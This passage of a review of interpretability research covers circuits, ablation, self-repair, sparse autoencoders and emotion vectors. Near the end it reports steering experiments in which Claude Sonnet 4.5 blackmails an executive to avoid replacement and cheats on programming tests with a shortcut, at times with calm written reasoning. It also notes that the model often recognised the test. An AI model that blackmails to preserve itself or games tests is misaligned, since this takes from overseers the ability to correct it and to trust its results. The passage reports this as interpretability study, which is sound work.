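| LLaMA-2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| LLaMA-3 | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 79.0% |

In the two LLaMA models, editing random neurons changed the answer nearly as well, but the change carried over less well to other names. Location therefore affects how well an edit generalises, even when it hardly affects whether the edit succeeds. The method also does less damage than ROME. After ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while after the finer edit it still gave Seattle. ROME's key identifies the subject but not the property to be changed, which may be why other properties change too.

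These results still don't establish where the model stores the facts. Pan and colleagues restricted their edits to a single layer of LLaMA-2, trying five layers from 5 to 25, and succeeded at least 99% of the time at each. The neurons they selected are also mostly in higher layers than the layers ROME edits.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found much more selective neurons by looking for ones that respond consistently to one person or place across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all the best candidates for 200 well-known names were in the first six layers. Reversing and tripling the activation of the "Obama" neuron reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, changing the candidate neuron's activation impaired recall for that name without disrupting the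 model.

The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for that name at the same position. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for a different name. They used only questions that the model could answer with the name present, and they tuned the strength of the activation for each name, which may have inflated the result. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

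This is better evidence than a successful edit alone, because intervening on the wrong neurons failed. But it is more about how the model accesses facts than where it stores them. One neuron seems to identify Obama, and later layers could then retrieve his wife's name or his birthplace. The same neuron responded to most misspellings of his name, as expected if it identifies the person.

### Facts planted in known weights

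To check whether a method finds where a model stores a fact, researchers need a model in which they already know the fact's location, much as Jonas and Kording needed a chip that engineers understood. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such models by training them on personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the weights available for this training. Ordinary text could change all the weights, which helped preserve the models' general abilities.

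They then tested unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model. Existing methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and later attacks could bring the details back. When they supplied the true location of the details, even a simple method erased them thoroughly and resisted the attacks much better.

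Knowing where a model stores a fact can therefore be very useful, even though causal tracing was little help in choosing where to edit. However, Boglioni and colleagues forced each group's details into a small set of weights. Ordinary training imposes no such limit, so a normal model may spread a fact over many more weights or store it in several places.

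## The name-choosing circuit and what happens when parts are removed

To complete a sentence about the Space Needle, a model has to retrieve one stored fact, but other sentences require it to carry out a small procedure on the text it has just read. To explain such a procedure, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that they claim carries it out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit of this kind, which chooses between two names. It belongs to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

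### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this right by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher score than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured the margin, which is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The average margin was 3.56.

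The researchers searched for the responsible heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence with three different names, copied one head's activity from that run into a run on the original sentence, and let the change reach only the output or a chosen group of later heads. This identified the heads that affect the margin directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

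| Heads | Number | Proposed function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers copy |
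| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their account also covers only the attention heads. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to choose the right name, and they did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

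### Removing the heads that supply the name

Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name should come next. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name, whereas the usual reasoning about lesions predicts that the model's performance would be ruined. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger fall, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablation alone would therefore make the name movers seem unimportant.

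The simplest version of the problem has two parts, A and B. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Parts still working | Score if either part suffices | Score if both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either part is enough on its own, each looks useless when removed alone, like the two sets of brain regions that Seghier and Price imagined. If both are necessary, removing either one eliminates the behavior. An experimenter could instead start with neither part working and restore one at a time. This would reveal both parts when either is enough, but neither part when each needs the other.

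The two procedures also give different results for real heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied head 9.9, a name mover (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero). Replacing its activity with activity from a sentence with unrelated names lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth among the 144 heads. Restoring its normal activity while the model processed the unrelated names raised the margin by 2.58, more than for any other head. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for both patterns among the circuit's connections. Inputs that are jointly necessary almost always come from heads with different functions. Where any one input suffices, the connection usually spans only a few layers.

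Wang and colleagues used the either-part case to test whether their circuit was complete. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the intact model perfectly, but if A is removed from both, the explanation scores 0 and the model still scores 1. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups, from both their circuit and the full model, the two margins stayed close. But a search for the worst case found sets that made the margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

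### Why other heads make up the loss

Researchers call this self-repair. When one part is ablated, the effects of other parts change in ways that partly preserve the behaviour. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensate for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout.

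Some of the repair happens without any part taking over the lost work. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, it lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers are predicting "Mary". When an experimenter ablates the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress and the score of "Mary" recovers. The two negative name movers account for 39% of the repair in this task.

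Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in several families of models reading ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up 0.3. They found such repair for many heads, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from word to word, sometimes exceeding the loss.

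They attributed possibly 30% of this compensation to normalisation, a routine step in which the model divides its state by a measure of the state's size. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which a head supplies 0.5, and that ablating the head makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The remaining 9.5 grows to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed what it does.

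Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers reduce the effects of the layers just before them, so some cancellation between layers may be routine.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which ablation hides because it tests only one level of disturbance. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

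They then set the core to a series of values and expressed each as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here *v* is the value the experimenter imposes, *m* is the neuron's average activation on the current statement and its partner, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the current statement, which is true, and 2 on its false partner, then *m* is 4 and Δ is −4.

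| Imposed value | Dose | Effect on the neuron's signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | +1 | Unchanged |
| 5 | +0.5 | Half as strong |
| 4 | 0 | No signal either way |
| 2 | −1 | Reversed |
| 0 | −2 | Reversed and twice as strong |

Setting this neuron to zero makes it push the model strongly toward the wrong answer instead of removing its influence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, because there is no reason to expect a part's neutral state to be zero. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts brings the dose closer to 0, but the dose still varies between pairs of statements.

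At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of later "directions", which are fixed patterns that a neuron, or a component of a head or layer, adds to the model's state. They gave a direction the activation it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin for the right answer fell. If a dormant backup switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it always responds in proportion to the core's signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

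E = b + γλ

The constant *b* is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. For one late neuron in Gemma-2-9B, *b* was −0.33 and γ was −0.73 on true statements. These values give a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. The neuron therefore pushes the model away from the right answer in the intact model, where the core supports that answer, and towards it at a dose of −1, where the core supports the wrong one.

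Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass the core's signal on. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of the direction's full range of response.

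They conclude that the apparent repair comes from an opposition already present in the intact model, which ablation lifts. If so, copy suppression by head 10.7 is one instance of a general rule. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

They also tested the rule on the name circuit, with two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last, 11.10, followed a curve, apparently because it responds to the core mainly through 10.7. When the researchers dosed 10.7 together with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight.

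### How much the dose account explains

The main experiment covers one true-or-false task and one answer word. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because they raise or lower words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other parts of the models.

The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a straight-line one. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. A curve with a squared term had about one-sixth of the line's error on the researchers' measure. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the range where the line holds. For example, replacing head 9.6's activity with its average fell outside that range for 40% of sentence pairs.

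A negative slope is also not enough to justify the word "opposition". In the intact model, where the dose is 1, a direction contributes *b* + γ to the margin. If *b* is 0.5 and γ is −0.2, it adds 0.3 there and 0.7 when the core's signal is reversed. It helps throughout this range, and helps more when the core fails, as one would expect of a backup.

The name circuit seems to contain both kinds of head. In the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 11.2 lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after they ablated the name movers, which fits the idea of a released opponent. Head 10.2 raised the margin by 0.05 before the ablation and by 0.31 after it. Three other heads on the original list of backups hardly changed. In Gong and colleagues' intact model, the backup heads contribute 0.57, which also suggests that, as a group, they help before any ablation.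 The dose account is therefore convincing about when the response arises, since the heads react to the name movers' signal all the time, but less convincing in its claim that they all work against the right answer.

### Removing parts in combination

An experimenter can find backups by removing the main parts first. The method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, gives each remaining head a score:

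growth = effect of removing the head after the main parts − effect of removing it from the intact model

If either A or B suffices, the growth in B's effect after the removal of A is 1 − 0 = 1. If both are necessary, the growth is 0 − 1 = −1, because B can do nothing without A. For an irrelevant part, it is 0. The real method measures effects on the model's whole set of next-word probabilities, so it does not require a known correct answer.

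A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the three name movers were treated as the main parts. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67%. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not simply detecting heads that matter in any damaged model. When they removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal activity, the margin fell by a further 0.90, so those heads account for much of the repair.

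However, the experimenter must already know which parts to remove first. The results were also less clear outside this well-known example. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher growth tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues use a method that does not require a list of main parts. They remove parts in many combinations and calculate each part's Shapley value, which is the amount the part adds on average over every order in which the parts could join. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. The group includes Konrad Kording, who had earlier lesioned a microprocessor one transistor at a time.

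If either A or B suffices, A adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is ½, and so is B's. We can therefore use Shapley values to find parts that single ablations miss. But if both A and B are necessary, A adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which also gives ½, so we can't tell from the Shapley values whether the two parts are backups for each other or are both needed.

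Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", blocks of neurons that the model chooses among for each token. They ranked the experts by their contributions to simple arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school mathematics word problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, while removing the top 40 reduced it to zero, so the ranking carried over from arithmetic to word problems. With 256 parts there are 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, so researchers can only estimate the Shapley values from a sample.

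### How the method shapes the circuit

The heads outside the name circuit don't have a fixed contribution either. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore reduced the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

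Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit on its own reproduced 87% of the full model's margin, a measure called faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this figure depends on how one removes the rest of the model. It fell when they replaced the removed parts' activity with activity from a single other sentence instead of an average. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's margin for the right name was larger than the full model's.

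The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score varies widely between sentences.

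Some of these choices determine which capacity is being explained, so different tests can both be valid. Setting a head's output to zero also deletes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the parts that work that out. Replacing the output with an average leaves that information in place, so a circuit can pass without those parts.

Comparisons between circuits are just as sensitive. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares a circuit for naming the category something belongs to with one for matching capitals and countries. Their overlap was 0.58, but sharing parts did not guarantee that one circuit could perform the other's task. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

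Circuits with few connections in common can also work equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that two such circuits will both preserve a model's accuracy if their contributions to the output match closely enough. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many alternative circuits.

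Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

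One of their findings is better supported because they tested it by ablation. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules had parts that the circuits for the separate rules lacked. When they ablated those parts in a model with few connections, the model got worse at the combined proofs but largely kept its accuracy on single-rule proofs.

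## Features and emotion vectors in language models

Researchers who search for circuits usually treat attention heads and neurons as the parts, because engineers built networks out of them. But single neurons often make poor parts. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no sensible function covers. Many researchers therefore describe networks in terms of features, each of which can extend across many neurons but is supposed to represent one thing.

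### Three features in two neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, instead of a neuron of its own.

Suppose that a network has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent whether a text is in French, contains a recipe or is about sport. It could use three directions at equal angles:

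| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron represents a single feature. Neuron 1 goes up for French and down for both recipes and sport. A feature can be read back by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A French text about neither topic produces the activations (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two, which become zero, so the reading is exactly right. A French recipe produces the sum of the two features' directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

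Superposition works best when few features are active at once. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since most topics are absent from most texts. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for far more directions than neurons, all nearly at right angles to each other, so they barely interfere. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on rarely active features and found that the networks learned to represent them in superposition.

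### Learning a dictionary of features

If a model does store features this way, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they represent. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on recorded states of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

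For a state *x*, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is, and then rebuilds the state from those features:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *fᵢ* is the activity of feature *i*, and *dᵢ* is its direction, with length 1. The directions together form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the state has numbers. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

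‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared difference penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the sum penalises activity, so the autoencoder has to describe each state with few active features. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Many of the resulting features are easier to describe than neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But the objective used to find features rewards short, accurate descriptions of a model's states, and does not require the features to be the parts that the model uses.

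### Do the features belong to the network?

If a dictionary lists a network's own parts, training the dictionary again from a different random starting point should produce much the same list. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this on one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty like the one above were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

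The features could still be real despite this result. Suppose a model has 400,000 features and each of two dictionaries contains a random 131,000 of them. About a third of the features in one dictionary would also appear in the other, even though every entry in both was correct. But neither dictionary would be complete, so researchers who found no feature for deception in one could not conclude that the model had none.

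Features also split as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three base64 features, including one mostly for digits and one mostly for letters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the coarser and finer sets of features.

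The two-neuron example shows that the training objective can create features, so the finer features in a larger dictionary may not have been in the network all along. A dictionary of three features describes a French recipe with "French" and "recipe", each active at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. The recipe's state, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a fourth feature pointing in that direction could describe it alone with a penalty of λ. If the dictionary has room, training will therefore favour a "French recipe" feature, although the network was built with only three features.

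In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that some features in larger dictionaries carried information that smaller ones had missed. But when they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions, an "Einstein" feature broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Making a dictionary larger therefore does not simply bring it closer to a final list of the smallest parts.

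In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then checked how well the description predicted its activity on other texts. Features from the untrained and trained transformers received similar scores.

A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for *dog* in it. Being able to describe a feature is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence of learning because it also responded to the bridge's name in other languages and to pictures of it, which random weights would not group together.

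### The salmon in the scanner

Neuroscientists had a similar embarrassment in 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared related to the task.

The mistake was testing thousands of points without a stricter threshold like the one Parker Jones and colleagues used to test phrenology. If a scan covers 8,000 points, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing by luck, about eight will pass whether the animal is alive or dead. The study helped prompt a wider re-examination of brain-imaging methods.

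*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in the activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests deals with the chance correlations. It is harder to handle results that are far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

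The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on other versions of the network and compare the results. Suppose a probe detects positive reviews with 85% accuracy in a trained model, and guessing would give 50%. If the probe reaches 75% in the same model with random weights, training accounts for only 10 of the 35 points above chance. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to see whether the result depends on what that block learned, or test a half-trained copy to see when the result appears. These comparisons are easy to run on a neural network, whereas neuroscientists cannot make a copy of a patient's brain with random connections.

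In the paper's tests, comparison with random networks eliminated some of the false discoveries from probes and greatly reduced other effects. The paper calls this comparison "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all do better on the trained network than on random ones. They may fit the same recordings equally well, or the network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, as with the backup heads in the name-choosing circuit. The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, including questions about interventions, and report how often its answers are wrong.

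### Vectors for 171 emotions

In Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tried to show that particular directions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a function. They chose the emotion concepts in advance instead of using an autoencoder to find them. They listed 171 words, from *afraid* to *worthless*, and had the model write 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms.

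The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its states over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all emotions. They also took out the main directions along which the model's states varied in neutral dialogues, to remove patterns unrelated to emotion. The result was a vector for each emotion. The method resembles a localizer in brain imaging.

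The vectors were active where one would expect. For example, the "afraid" vector responded to a message about a break-in and the "sad" vector to one about a dead dog, though neither message named the emotion. In a more demanding test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. Only the dose varied between prompts, and the "terrified" vector was more active for a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, especially in later layers.

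The vectors' activity just before the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. So the vectors partly reflect the reply the model is about to give, which may differ in tone from the user's message.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether part of this evidence could also be obtained from static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other in ordinary text. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions.

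The averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Forbidding the word *desperate* does not remove the words that tend to accompany it. For example, one of Anthropic's stories about desperation features a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. Reading an emotion from a model's activations therefore does not show that the model represents it in any deeper sense.

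Barenholtz did not have Claude's results on the same stories, so the comparison can't show how much better Claude's vectors would do. A direct comparison was possible for another published claim, that Llama-2 represents where places are. Averaged word vectors accounted for about half of the variation in latitude and longitude, while Llama-2's activations accounted for 88%. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, not from locating them within it. Averaged word vectors cannot test the Tylenol result, in which almost nothing changes except a number. That result is therefore better evidence that Claude's vectors reflect the meaning of a whole message than the stories are.

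### Steering

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's states while it was working, a method called steering:

new state = old state + s × N × v

Here *v* is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, *N* is the average length of the model's states in that layer, and *s* is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical state, and a negative strength subtracts one.

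In the best-known test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the situation as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is honestly possible. It could pass by using a shortcut that worked on the test lists but would give wrong sums for others.

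| Behaviour | Vector | Strength −0.05 | No steering | Strength +0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the list task | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. The change did not always show in the model's written reasoning. When steered towards desperation on the list task, the model cheated but wrote in calm, methodical language, while steering it away from calm produced outbursts in capital letters.

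The researchers also measured the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between every pair, then converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another is chosen over it about 77% of the time.

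Several checks suggest that not just any disturbance would have had these effects. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results do not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Weak steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Vectors made from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion had little effect on blackmail. When the researchers steered the model and asked it what had just happened, it did not describe events from the stories, which suggests that the vectors carry more than the stories' plots.

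### What steering can establish

These experiments show that adding the vectors can change what the model does. They provide less evidence about what the vectors do without intervention, because something that can cause a behaviour may not be its usual cause. Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness is reason for similar caution, since they could control that behaviour equally well from randomly chosen attention heads.

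The preference experiment is the weakest in this respect because it used a strength of 0.5, ten times that in the table. At 0.5, the "blissful" vector made the model describe defrauding elderly people as making someone's day brighter, without mentioning fraud. The model may have preferred the steered activity because it no longer represented what the activity was. At 0.3, its output still identified the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming", which is better evidence that the vector changes how the model evaluates an activity.

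The evidence that the vectors normally play a role in blackmail is stronger, because the researchers also measured them without steering. They ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each. Blackmail tended to be more common in versions that made the "desperate" vector more active and less common in those that made the "calm" vector more active. The steering results make a causal link more plausible, although a more threatening email could increase both the "desperate" vector's activity and blackmail without one causing the other.

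The activity of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted the model's preferences about equally well in every layer the researchers examined, but steering the model by adding to these vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Correlation alone would therefore have been misleading about where in the model the vectors influence its choices.

Subtracting the "desperate" vector eliminated blackmail in the scenario, but this does not show that blackmail requires the vector, because steering subtracts the same amount whatever the vector's activity was before. Subtracting 0.05 from an activity of 0.02, for example, leaves −0.03 rather than zero. Ablations that set a neuron to zero can overshoot in the same way, as Ahmad and colleagues showed. Activation patching tests the vector's normal role more directly. An experimenter could set the vector's activity in the blackmail scenario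 to its level in a version where the model is not about to be replaced. If blackmail then fell from 22% to 10%, the normal increase in the vector's activity would account for about half of the blackmail.

The name of a vector also needs evidence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, defends the word "desperate" by saying that it refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects, but such a pattern can still have the wrong name. Besides *desperate*, the vector raises the probability of *urgent* and *bankrupt*, and it was highly active when the model urged a suicidal user to call a helpline. "Urgency" would also fit these cases. To choose between the names, researchers could compare the vector's activity during a calm but urgent request with its activity in a desperate situation with nothing left to do.

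Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say that it does not imply subjective experience. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and did not find a convincing one, though they do not rule it out. They also say that other mechanisms must contribute to blackmail and cheating. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence of emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

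### Is there one right list of parts?

Neurons, dictionary entries and emotion vectors are three ways to divide up a model's activity. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that one of these, or some division not yet found, must be the true one. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and a part at one level usually has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone who wants to stop a model from cheating may need a different division from someone who wants to know how it does arithmetic.

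This makes feature splitting less worrying, because "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be useful, just as "organ" and "cell" are. It helps less when two dictionaries differ only in their random seed. Both describe the same level, so a researcher still has to decide which to believe where they disagree.

Williams and colleagues also note that "feature" can mean either the vehicle, which is the pattern of activity inside the network, or the content, which is what that pattern represents. This distinction helps in interpreting the evidence on emotion vectors. Steering changes the vehicle, so it can show that the pattern affects behaviour without showing whether the pattern represents desperation or urgency.

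### Roles and fillers

A list of active features also leaves out which item fills which role. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same state. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of recording these roles the binding problem.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose a different unit, a filler bound to a role. In the first sentence, *cats* fills the subject role and *dogs* fills the object role. Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, introduced the mathematics in 1990. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is the grid of numbers produced by multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r*. The grids for all the pairs are then added together.

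Suppose that *cats* is (1, 0), *dogs* is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

cats chase dogs: cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 1]

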